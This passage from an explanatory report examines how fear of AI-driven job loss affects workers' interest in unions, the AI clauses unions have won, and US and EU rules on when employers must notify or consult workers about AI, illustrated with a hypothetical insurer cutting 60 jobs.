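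The 50 percent figure was 30 points worse than expected for a cashier who had guessed 20 percent, and 30 points better for one who had guessed 80 percent. Because the figure was shown to workers at random, cashiers who saw it can be compared with cashiers who had the same initial fear but didn't see it, and differences in their work or temperament shouldn't affect the result on average.

In the control group, the average stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union was 49 percent. Bad news raised it:

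| Risk shown, compared with the participant's own estimate | Effect on likelihood of joining or staying in a union |
|---|---|
| 50 to 100 points higher | +9.3 points |
| Up to 50 points higher | +2.8 points |
| Lower | No clear effect |

Across all participants, the likelihood of joining rose by about 6.3 points for each 100 points of bad news, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12 points. The cashier who guessed 20 percent and saw 50 would become about 2 points more likely to join. Attributing the figure to experts rather than to other workers made little difference.

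Besides these causal results, Golin and Rauh found a correlation between fear of job loss and interest in unions that had nothing to do with the information. After they controlled for occupation, earnings, personality and other characteristics, workers who felt certain of losing their jobs rated their likelihood of joining or staying in a union about 13.5 points higher than workers who saw no risk. Fear may not explain all of that difference. Bad management, for example, could lead a worker both to expect to lose their job and to want a union.

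Bad news had no significant effect on workers' plans to retrain. The correlation alone would have suggested that it increased them, because workers who were certain of losing their jobs said they were about 19 points more likely to retrain than those who saw no risk.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It measured intentions within a survey that typically took 14 minutes, and telling a researcher that you might join a union is much easier than signing a card at work. Golin and Rauh tested 20 separate outcomes, from tax rates to voting. Two of them, including union intentions, responded to the size of the news at the usual 5 percent significance level, and chance alone would produce about one. Effects were larger for worse news, which makes a fluke less likely, but another experiment would help. The data also predate ChatGPT, so workers may react differently to such figures now.

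The estimate could also be too low. It measures the effect of the gap participants saw, and many may not have fully believed the figure. If their beliefs moved only halfway toward it, the effect of an actual change in belief would be about twice as large.

None of the participants heard anything from their employer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an employer's silence. But it casts doubt on the idea that talking about AI keeps unions away. Participants who heard bad news became more interested in unions than the control group, which heard nothing, and good news didn't make people less interested. If messages from employers worked in the same way, an honest warning about job cuts would increase interest in unions, and reassurance wouldn't reduce it.

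Employers can offer things researchers can't, such as retraining, a date for the decision or a promise to find people other work. Workers also tend to find out about job cuts eventually, so an employer that says nothing may only delay the reaction, and some of its staff may then be angry about the secrecy as well. Still, when the news is bad, candor alone may not make staff less interested in a union.

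### Disputes in which workers cited AI

In the 2026 disputes where workers cited AI, they mostly objected to the changes themselves or to having no control over them. Workers also complained about poor communication, but alongside other grievances.

The case closest to silence is at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, where staff sought recognition in July for a union, Wiki Workers United. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quotes a speaker named Bernick, who said the systems were not really effective unless workers had a say and could make their work more strenuous. The Communications Workers of America, the parent union, said recent events had greatly increased workers' concerns about transparency, trust and the foundation's future.

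One of those events was the foundation's decision in May to disband its Community Tech team, which connected it with the volunteers who update Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedia editors said in a petition with 1,190 signatures that most of the team were union members. If so, the union had support before the team was disbanded, and the closure can't have been the original reason for organizing. Lack of transparency is clearly one of the staff's grievances, but this case can't show whether they would have organized if management had explained its AI plans better.

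AI may also be making tech workers more open to unions, which are rare in their industry. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reported in October that AI and immigration enforcement were giving Silicon Valley's white-collar workers new reasons to unionize. Those reasons may not lead to new unions, and it is hard to separate AI's effect from that of immigration enforcement.

Yale University's clerical and technical workers already have a union, UNITE HERE Local 34, which represents nearly 4,000 of them. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes a report in which the union accuses the university of quietly shrinking its workforce through "passive automation", without mass layoffs. The report is the union's own account, and the article appeared in *People's World*, a left-wing and strongly pro-union publication. Still, the kind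 of change the union alleges is easy to keep quiet about. If a department stops replacing administrators who retire, for example, it never has to announce a layoff, and the remaining staff may notice only that they have more to do.

*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside the US, workers at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai voted 92 percent in favor of authorizing a strike in June. They wanted a veto over the robots the company planned to bring into its factories. An authorization vote allows a union to call a strike but doesn't mean one will happen. These workers already knew the robots were coming, so better communication alone would not have met their demand.

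### Petitions and membership

Union election petitions appear to be falling, which suggests that worries about AI are not sending large numbers of workers to unions. *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), from Fisher Phillips, another management-side law firm, reported in September that union filings had been declining, based on the firm's own tracking of organizing activity.

In a Gallup survey published on September 1, 71 percent of Americans approved of unions, the highest share since 73 percent in 1959. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents approved. But many people who approve of unions don't want to start one at their own workplace. Organizing takes time and can put a worker in conflict with a manager.

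The decline in filings doesn't prove that AI has no effect. A union may postpone a petition because it expects unfavorable decisions from the NLRB under President Trump, even if the workers want to unionize. The number of petitions also swings widely for other reasons. It rose 27 percent in the Board's 2024 fiscal year, according to Littler's 2025 report, when the employers Littler surveyed rarely heard employees mention AI. If worries about AI led to an extra 5 percent, or about 160 petitions a year, a swing that large would hide them. Petitions also don't record why workers signed.

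Membership figures are no clearer. The Economic Policy Institute reports that unionization rose in both the public and private sectors in 2025. In the public sector, the share of workers with union representation rose from 35.7 to 36.4 percent, a gain of 236,000 people. Among federal workers it rose from 29.9 to 31.1 percent, the largest one-year increase since 2011. The institute thinks the cause was probably the Trump administration's treatment of federal employees and their unions, which has little to do with AI.

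An effect of AI would also be hard to see in the national total, because unions are rare in much of the office work that AI can do. Even if membership in those jobs doubled, the national rate would barely change. Petitions from software companies, law offices, publishers and call centers would be better evidence, ideally alongside a survey of why the workers signed.

Workers can also show discontent without a union. According to Carolino, 30 percent of Littler's 2026 respondents said employees had become more vocal or disruptive on social media since the beginning of 2025, and 24 percent said the same about public forums. The article doesn't connect these answers with AI.

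### A direct relationship or bargaining power

Littler argues that workers mainly want an employer that listens. Levine said in Littler's 2025 report that most employees would still rather deal with their employer directly if it takes engagement seriously. The finding that many employees organized because they wanted input supports part of this argument, since an employer can offer input without a union.

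The evidence that most employees prefer a direct relationship with their employer is thinner. Littler's report cites no survey that asked them. Low union membership doesn't prove it, because a worker who wants a union needs a majority of voting colleagues to agree, and most workplaces never hold a vote. Unions' high win rate in elections doesn't disprove it, since unions tend to seek elections where they already have support. In Golin and Rauh's control group, the average likelihood of joining a union was 49 percent, which suggests that many workers are at least open to joining, though the figure includes people who were already members.

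Unions and their allies object that an employer can listen carefully to workers and still do what it had planned. The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups on November 30, 2026. The brief argues that workers need "countervailing power" because the labor market already favors employers. It says that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need, and that unions enable them to win that protection. It asks Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organize.

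The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of US unions. SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* reports that the federation represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions, and that the initiative is the labor movement's first comprehensive attempt to set principles for AI at work. Weykamp (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Punching In* that union leaders at a spring 2026 summit called on Congress and state legislatures to regulate workplace AI. The federation's president wanted rules against surveillance in bathrooms, the use of workers' data without their consent, and firing by app. Employers could not meet any of these demands just by communicating more clearly.

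The two sides disagree most about what happens when meeting a worker's objection would cost the employer money. Suppose a hospital tells its 40 medical coders in January that it plans to automate half of their work by December, and holds monthly forums to hear their views. The coders point out that the software makes mistakes with rare diagnoses, and the hospital keeps two more people to check them. The hospital and the coders both benefit, without a union. Then the coders ask the hospital to share the savings by letting them work shorter hours for the same pay. The hospital can refuse without negotiating if they have no union. If they have one, it would generally have to negotiate, though it would not have to agree.

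Littler's approach works best on problems of the first kind, where the employer lacks information that would change its decision. Unions have the stronger argument on the second kind. Many decisions about AI involve both kinds, and an employer that has only offered a forum may not notice the difference.

Unions, like Littler, have something to gain from their argument, since they need members. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports an AFL-CIO poll in which workers supported limits on workplace AI by wide margins and trusted unions more than either political party to push for policies that protect them. The comparison with political parties doesn't show whether workers trust unions more than their employers, which is what matters for Littler's claim.

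Bargaining also has a limited reach, since about 130 million workers have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild, a union for journalists and other media workers, told Axios that the only meaningful limits on workplace AI were coming from union bargaining. If he is right, most workers have no meaningful limits on how AI is used in their workplaces. A union doesn't guarantee that jobs will survive, either. Local 34 says Yale's workforce is shrinking despite the union's contract.

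### What AI clauses require

The Economic Policy Institute reports that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. Some of the best-known clauses on AI date from 2023, before most of the disputes described above.

The Writers Guild of America's contract with the Hollywood studios, which followed a strike of nearly five months, let writers use AI with the company's consent but prohibited the company from requiring it. Studios had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated, and they couldn't use such material to reduce a writer's credit. The duty to disclose is a narrow form of proactive communication that protects writers' interests, because a writer who knows that a draft came from software can negotiate the job accordingly.

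The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule that producers must get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica of that actor, and must pay for its use. This gives each actor a veto over one use of AI, which is much narrower than the veto Hyundai's workers wanted over robots in their factories.

In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union, part of UNITE HERE, negotiated contracts that let the large casino companies introduce new technology but required them to give workers advance notice. The companies also had to pay workers severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology or AI eliminated their jobs.

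Severance doesn't help workers who keep their jobs but under worse conditions. According to Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, UNITE HERE pointed out in its September 2026 report on automation that technology can transform jobs as well as replace them. A hotel might keep all its housekeepers but use software to decide which rooms they clean and how quickly. To protect them, a union would need a contract clause on workloads or on how managers may use the software's data.

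The notice clause in the Las Vegas contract requires something close to what Littler advises employers to do voluntarily. An employer can drop a voluntary briefing when it becomes inconvenient, but if it breaks the clause, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator.

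## When must employers tell or consult workers about AI?

US employers with unionized workers generally have to notify the union and bargain before AI changes working conditions or eliminates jobs. No general federal law entitles workers without a union to hear about an employer's AI plans, and employers must give advance notice under federal law only for large layoffs. European Union law requires many employers to consult workers' representatives while a plan can still change.

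Suppose an insurer with 500 employees at one office plans to use an AI system for processing claims that will change 100 jobs and eliminate 60 others. What the insurer must tell its staff depends on whether they have a union, which state or country they work in, and how it carries out the cuts.

### With a union: the decision and its effects

US law requires unionized employers to negotiate over proposed changes to certain matters, called mandatory subjects of bargaining, which include pay, hours, workloads and most layoffs. An employer breaks the National Labor Relations Act if it changes one of them without first giving the union notice and a chance to bargain, as the NLRB explained in its 2024 decision in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*.

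The insurer would therefore have to negotiate over much of what happens to the 100 employees whose jobs change, such as new productivity targets or discipline for overriding the software. It is less clear whether the insurer would have to negotiate over adopting the system, because the two main Supreme Court decisions support different answers.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save money. The new workers did the same jobs in the same plant, and the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court held that the company didn't have to bargain over ending the contract. It reasoned that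 when a business decision eliminates jobs, employers should have to bargain over the decision only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

Neither case settled whether employers must bargain over automation. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result in *Fibreboard* but wrote that the ruling should not force employers to bargain over investing in labor-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance*, the Court expressly took no position on automation and said it should be decided on the facts of each case.

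Much depends on whether the union could offer anything that might change the decision. If the 60 jobs cost the insurer $3.6 million a year ($60,000 each) and the AI system costs $2 million, the union could try to find $1.6 million in other savings. That resembles *Fibreboard*, where labor costs were the reason for the change. If the insurer were leaving the claims business altogether, the union would have little to offer, and the case would look more like *First National Maintenance*.

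An employer that can make the decision alone must still bargain over its effects. For the insurer, these would include severance pay, retraining, transfers and the order in which people leave. The Court required this bargaining "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", so the insurer couldn't wait until the 60 employees had gone.

But the usual penalty for skipping effects bargaining is small. Under a formula from the Board's 1968 decision in *Transmarine Navigation*, the laid-off workers receive back pay for a limited period of at least two weeks. For 60 people earning $60,000 a year, the minimum comes to about $138,000, which an employer in a hurry might accept.

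Bargaining gives the union time, information and a chance to propose alternatives. If negotiations reach a genuine deadlock, the insurer can generally impose its final offer, but it can't change terms in a current contract without the union's consent.

### What a union can find out

A union needs to know about an AI system to bargain over it. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), the Supreme Court confirmed that employers must provide information relevant to a union's work, and it interpreted relevance broadly. The insurer's union could ask for the timetable, the list of affected jobs, the results of any trial of the system and the calculation behind the figure of 60.

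Information about the employees the union represents is presumed relevant, but the union would have to explain why it needed the insurer's contract with the software vendor. The insurer could object that the contract is confidential, but it would then normally have to look for a compromise, such as letting the union's adviser read the contract without keeping a copy.

The duty to provide information generally begins when the union asks. The insurer doesn't have to volunteer its staffing forecast while it is testing the software and hasn't proposed any change. A union that asks about AI trials every few months will probably learn more than one that waits for an announcement, especially if the employer is shrinking its workforce by not replacing people who leave.

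### When a contract waives bargaining

Many union contracts include a management-rights clause, which lists matters the employer may decide alone. The insurer might argue that the union gave up its right to bargain over AI by signing such a clause. *Endurance*, a case about a waste company that put cameras in its trucks, made that argument harder to win.

Under *Endurance*, an employer must bargain unless the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain, according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. A clause written in general terms doesn't waive that right for a subject it doesn't mention, according to the decision as quoted in Labor Notes' *Dark Clouds Gather at the National Labor Relations Board*. So a clause letting the insurer "manage the business" would not be enough. One letting it "introduce new technology" might allow it to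 install the system without bargaining, but probably not to lay off 60 people because of it.

*Endurance* replaced the contract coverage test, which the Board had adopted in 2019 in *MV Transportation*. As Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* explains, the question under that test is whether the contract's ordinary language gives the employer authority for what it did. The union doesn't need to have mentioned the particular change. Under this test, the insurer could argue that a right to introduce technology and set staffing levels covers the whole plan.

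*Endurance* may not last. Crystal Carey, the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, announced in August that she would urge the Board to return to *MV Transportation* (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*). Regional offices must keep applying existing law in the meantime, and the law firm Jackson Lewis advises employers that existing precedent controls until the Board changes it.

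The Board now has the votes to follow her. On August 7, the Senate confirmed one new member and reconfirmed another, giving Republicans a 3–1 majority. By tradition the Board overrules precedent only with three votes in favor, so the previous 2–1 majority left the most disputed rulings in place. Taft expects the Board to overrule *Endurance*, but that must wait for a suitable case. The firm expects the reversals to be spread over 12 to 24 months.

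The new majority overturned its first precedent on September 23, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. That ruling concerned discipline for outbursts during protected activity, so *Endurance* still stood at that point. The insurer would take a risk by acting as though the Board had already changed the rule.

An employer might also win in court under the older test. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review any Board decision, and it rejected the waiver standard before 2019, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*. But most federal appeals courts apply the waiver standard, so the outcome could depend on which court hears the appeal.

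Carey also plans to challenge two 2023 decisions on changes that follow an employer's past practice. In her view, these decisions slow down contracts by requiring bargaining over every issue, even when an employer has long acted the same way. If the Board agrees, an employer that has upgraded its software every year may try to present an AI system as another upgrade. The union could reply that the AI system, unlike the earlier upgrades, would eliminate 60 jobs.

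### Without a union: when 60 layoffs require notice

If its employees have no union, the insurer can generally change the 100 jobs without telling anyone in advance. Most American workers are employed "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. Individual contracts can promise more protection, and discrimination law limits whom the insurer may dismiss, but neither creates a general right to be told about new technology.

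The main exception is the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It applies to employers with at least 100 employees, not counting most part-time staff. A covered employer must give 60 days' written notice to affected workers or their union, and to state and local officials, before either of two events:

- a mass layoff, in which a single site loses at least 500 jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 jobs that make up a third or more of its workforce
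- a plant closing, in which an employer shuts a site, or an operating unit within it, and at least 50 people there lose their jobs within 30 days

The insurer's 60 layoffs wouldn't count as a mass layoff because they are 12 percent of the office's workforce, far below a third. They could still count as a plant closing if all 60 people worked in a distinct unit, such as a document-processing department, and the insurer closed that unit. If the insurer cut 60 people from six departments that stayed open, it wouldn't have to give federal notice.

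Whether the Act applies also depends on how workers are spread across offices. If the insurer had three offices and all 60 people worked at one with 150 employees, they would be 40 percent of that site and the Act would apply. If a dozen of the 60 retired or resigned voluntarily, the insurer would lay off only 48 people, which is below the threshold of 50. Dismissing 30 people in January and 30 in February wouldn't avoid the Act, because related layoffs within 90 days generally count together. Waiting until June to dismiss the second group probably would.

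Some states have stricter rules. The table below assumes the insurer lays off 60 full-time employees within 30 days at its only office, which has 500 employees, and does not close a distinct unit.

| Law | Notice required? | Length of notice when the law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | No | 60 days |
| New York | No | 90 days |
| California | Yes | 60 days |
| New Jersey | Yes | 90 days, plus severance pay |

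California and New Jersey have no one-third requirement for a layoff of 50 or more people. New York has one, but employers there must give notice of a unit closing once 25 people lose their jobs.

An employer that violates the federal Act can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. No federal agency enforces the Act, so workers or their union have to sue. Sixty days' notice also gives workers little time to retrain. The notice doesn't have to mention AI, so the insurer could comply without explaining why the jobs are ending.

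Another federal law gives older workers some information when they are dismissed. If the insurer asks a group of employees to give up age discrimination claims in exchange for severance, it must give those aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider the offer. It must also tell them the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it kept in the same group. This helps an employee judge whether the selection was fair, but it comes too late to affect the decision.

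### New York's question about automation

New York added a question about technology to its layoff notice form in March 2025. Employers must state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, identify the technology, such as AI or robots. According to press reports, no employer answered yes in the first months.

Workers in New York may still have lost jobs to AI. The question applies only to layoffs large enough to require a notice, and employers judge the cause themselves. An employer that adopts AI while reorganizing after a bad year could honestly give the reorganization as the reason. The form also doesn't record decisions not to hire.

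### Notice laws for AI that makes decisions about people

Most state and local laws on workplace AI require employers to give notice when they use AI to help make decisions about a person, but not when AI takes over that person's work.

Under a law New York City has enforced since July 2023, employers must give candidates and employees at least ten business days' notice before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge. In California, privacy rules due to apply from January 1, 2027 will require many larger businesses to give notice before they use automated systems to make significant employment decisions.

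In Illinois, the insurer could install AI software to process claims without giving notice under the state's AI law, but it would have to tell the 160 affected employees if it used AI to rank them and choose which 60 to dismiss. Those 60 might reasonably think the claims software mattered more, since it was the reason for the dismissals.

California nearly adopted a broader rule. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required employers to give 30 days' written notice before using an automated system for a wide range of employment decisions. Even that bill mainly covered systems that manage people, so it wouldn't have created a general duty to announce job losses caused by AI.

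In Littler's policy survey from early 2026, nearly nine in ten employers said they had felt some effect from new state and local workplace laws over the previous year. Of those, 41 percent named AI use in employment processes as an affected area, which is about 36 percent of all respondents. Among large organizations, the share was 57 percent.

President Trump's administration wants fewer such laws. Littler says the administration favors lighter regulation and aims to limit what states can do on AI. But a president's order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply unless Congress or a court overrides the law.

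The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs due to AI, new hires, positions left unfilled and retraining. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

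Such a law would give the public better figures than New York's form, mainly because it would cover unfilled positions. It wouldn't warn the insurer's employees, because a quarterly report describes cuts that have already happened. Companies would still have to decide which job losses to attribute to AI.

### What employers may say

Employers are mostly free to talk about AI. The National Labor Relations Act protects employers' opinions as long as they contain no threat of reprisal or force and no promise of benefit. These limits matter most when workers are considering a union.

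*NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969) is the leading case on employers' predictions about unionization. One of the employers had suggested to its workers that a union would probably strike and that the plant might then close. The Supreme Court held that an employer's prediction must rest on objective fact and concern "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". Otherwise it may amount to a threat.

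The insurer can tell its staff that the new system will probably end 60 jobs, since that forecast has nothing to do with a union. A manager who adds that the company will automate faster if the staff unionize is very likely making an unlawful threat, because automating faster would be the company's choice. Even a welcome guarantee that nobody will lose a job to AI may be unlawful a week before a union election, if the insurer makes it to influence the vote.

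The same applies to asking for complaints. An employer that starts holding forums during a union campaign may imply that it will fix problems if workers reject the union, but one that has held them for years can usually continue. Employers therefore have a legal reason to start forums early, apart from any effect on anxiety.

It has also become riskier for employers to make Littler's argument that workers are better off dealing with them directly. Under the Board's older rule, employers could always lawfully tell workers that a union would change that relationship. Since *Siren Retail*, a 2024 decision involving Starbucks, the Board has judged such predictions case by case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). Carey wants the Board to restore the older rule.

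In another 2024 case, *Amazon.com Services*, the Board ruled that employers can't require workers to attend meetings where management gives its views on unionization. Maynard Nexsen's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Roadmap for Reversing Biden-Era Labor Decisions* explains that such meetings were previously lawful if they contained no threats or promises, and Carey wants that rule back too. The insurer can still require everyone to attend a briefing on its AI system, but it would risk violating the *Amazon* ruling if a manager used the last ten minutes to argue against a union.

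A California law would protect workers who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions, including opinions on joining a union, which the law counts as political. In October 2026, a federal appeals court kept the law blocked. *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (Bruenig, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the state's argument that it was regulating conduct and not speech.

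A careless remark can have large consequences under *Cemex*, a 2023 decision that lets the Board order an employer to bargain with a union without a new election if the employer's unlawful conduct spoiled the first one. Carey also opposes that decision, and Taft expects the Board to overturn it. For now, the decision gives employers' lawyers a reason to check what supervisors plan to tell staff about AI.

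### Committees that may be unlawful

The National Labor Relations Act limits how a non-union employer can give staff real influence. It prohibits employers from dominating or supporting a "labor organization", and defines that term broadly enough to include some employee committees. Congress passed the rule in 1935 to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled.

*Electromation* (1992) concerned an Indiana manufacturer that responded to complaints by creating committees of workers and managers on subjects such as absenteeism and pay. The company chose the subjects and set the rules. The Board held that the committees were unlawful because their employee members represented colleagues and dealt with management over working conditions.

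The insurer could break the same rule by setting up a committee of ten employees who speak for their departments, propose limits on the new software and wait for management's answer. Town halls, suggestion boxes and surveys are generally safe, because they collect individual views. Groups that only brainstorm, or that have the power to make the decisions themselves, are usually lawful too.

An employer can lawfully give workers very little influence or quite a lot, but it has to be careful with ordinary back-and-forth consultation. Some of the workers who told JFF they were actively involved in discussions about AI may sit on committees that would be found unlawful if someone filed a charge. The usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, so the practical risk for a well-meaning employer is modest.

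### Consultation in the European Union

A 2002 EU directive requires employers to inform and consult employee representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized, which is roughly what *Electromation* makes difficult in the US. Each EU country can apply the directive either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. The insurer's plan to change 100 jobs would very probably qualify, even if nobody lost a job.

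The 60 job losses would also trigger a 1998 directive on collective redundancies. At a workplace with 300 or more employees, it applies once an employer is considering at least 30 dismissals within 30 days. Countries may instead use a threshold of 20 dismissals within 90 days. The insurer would have to explain its reasons in writing and consult representatives about how to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their consequences. It would also have to notify a public authority, and the dismissals generally couldn't take effect until 30 days later.

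The same 60 layoffs might require no notice under US federal law. The duty also begins earlier in Europe, where the insurer must consult while it is still considering the cuts. Under the WARN Act, it can make a final decision before sending notice.

Both directives require employers to consult with a view to reaching an agreement, but an employer that has consulted properly can go ahead without one. The consultation is with workers' representatives, so the rules help less in workplaces that have none. National law can require more. In Germany, for example, a works council elected by employees has a right to be told about planned uses of AI and can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess them.

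The EU's AI Act adds a narrower duty. Before using a "high-risk" AI system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected employees. High-risk systems include those for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance, and assigning tasks based on behavior or personal traits. As with the American state laws, the rule probably wouldn't cover software that only processes claims, even if it eliminated 60 jobs.

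This duty was due to begin in August 2026, along with the Act's other employment provisions that HRD's *European employers unprepared for pay transparency and AI reforms* describes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, and by November 2026 Littler was describing the EU rules as delayed. The older consultation directives don't depend on the AI Act, so the insurer must still consult about job cuts.

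Employers had not been ready for the original date. In Littler's 2025 European survey, 18 percent felt very prepared for the AI Act, according to HRD. A year later, 93 percent had taken some action to prepare, but only a quarter had made anyone responsible for compliance, according to *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), a post that LawFuel labels as sponsored.

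### Does the rise in European job cuts mean consultation fails?

The figures on AI job cuts don't show whether consultation protects jobs. Littler found that the share of European employers cutting jobs because of AI rose from 13 to 28 percent in a year, while the American share was 11 percent in March.

The 15-point rise is probably too large to be chance. If the two European samples, of about 400 and 500 respondents, were random, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 5 points. But the mix of respondents may have changed. In the 2026 survey, which ran in August and September, Littler reports that 51 percent held C-suite posts, the most senior executive jobs. Littler's *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025) gives a figure of 64 percent for a broader category, "C-suite or leadership positions".

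Even a perfectly measured rise would be weak evidence about the effect of consultation, because the main consultation laws were in force in both years, while employers' use of AI changed much more. Testing whether consultation made a difference would require comparing employers that consulted thoroughly with similar employers that did not, and the 28 percent figure combines the two groups.

The 28 percent figure also counts employers, not jobs. Suppose three companies each plan to cut 60 jobs. The first cuts all 60 after a token meeting. The second consults its staff, finds other work for 40 of the workers and cuts 20 jobs. The third drops its plan after worker representatives show that the software makes too many mistakes. The first two count equally toward the figure, and the third doesn't count. Consultation could have saved 100 of the 180 jobs, even though two of the three companies would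 still report cuts.

Comparing Europe with the US is no more helpful, because the US figure is about five months older and the two groups of employers may differ in size and industry. European employers could be cutting more jobs despite consulting workers, or they could have cut even more without consulting them.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure. Among European employers whose workforce measures affected existing staff, 36 percent reported formal legal challenges, according to LawFuel. Some employees may have sued because their employer failed to consult them, which would show that the rules give workers some power but that employers don't always follow them. Others may have sued over discrimination or severance pay, disputes that even thorough consultation might not have prevented.
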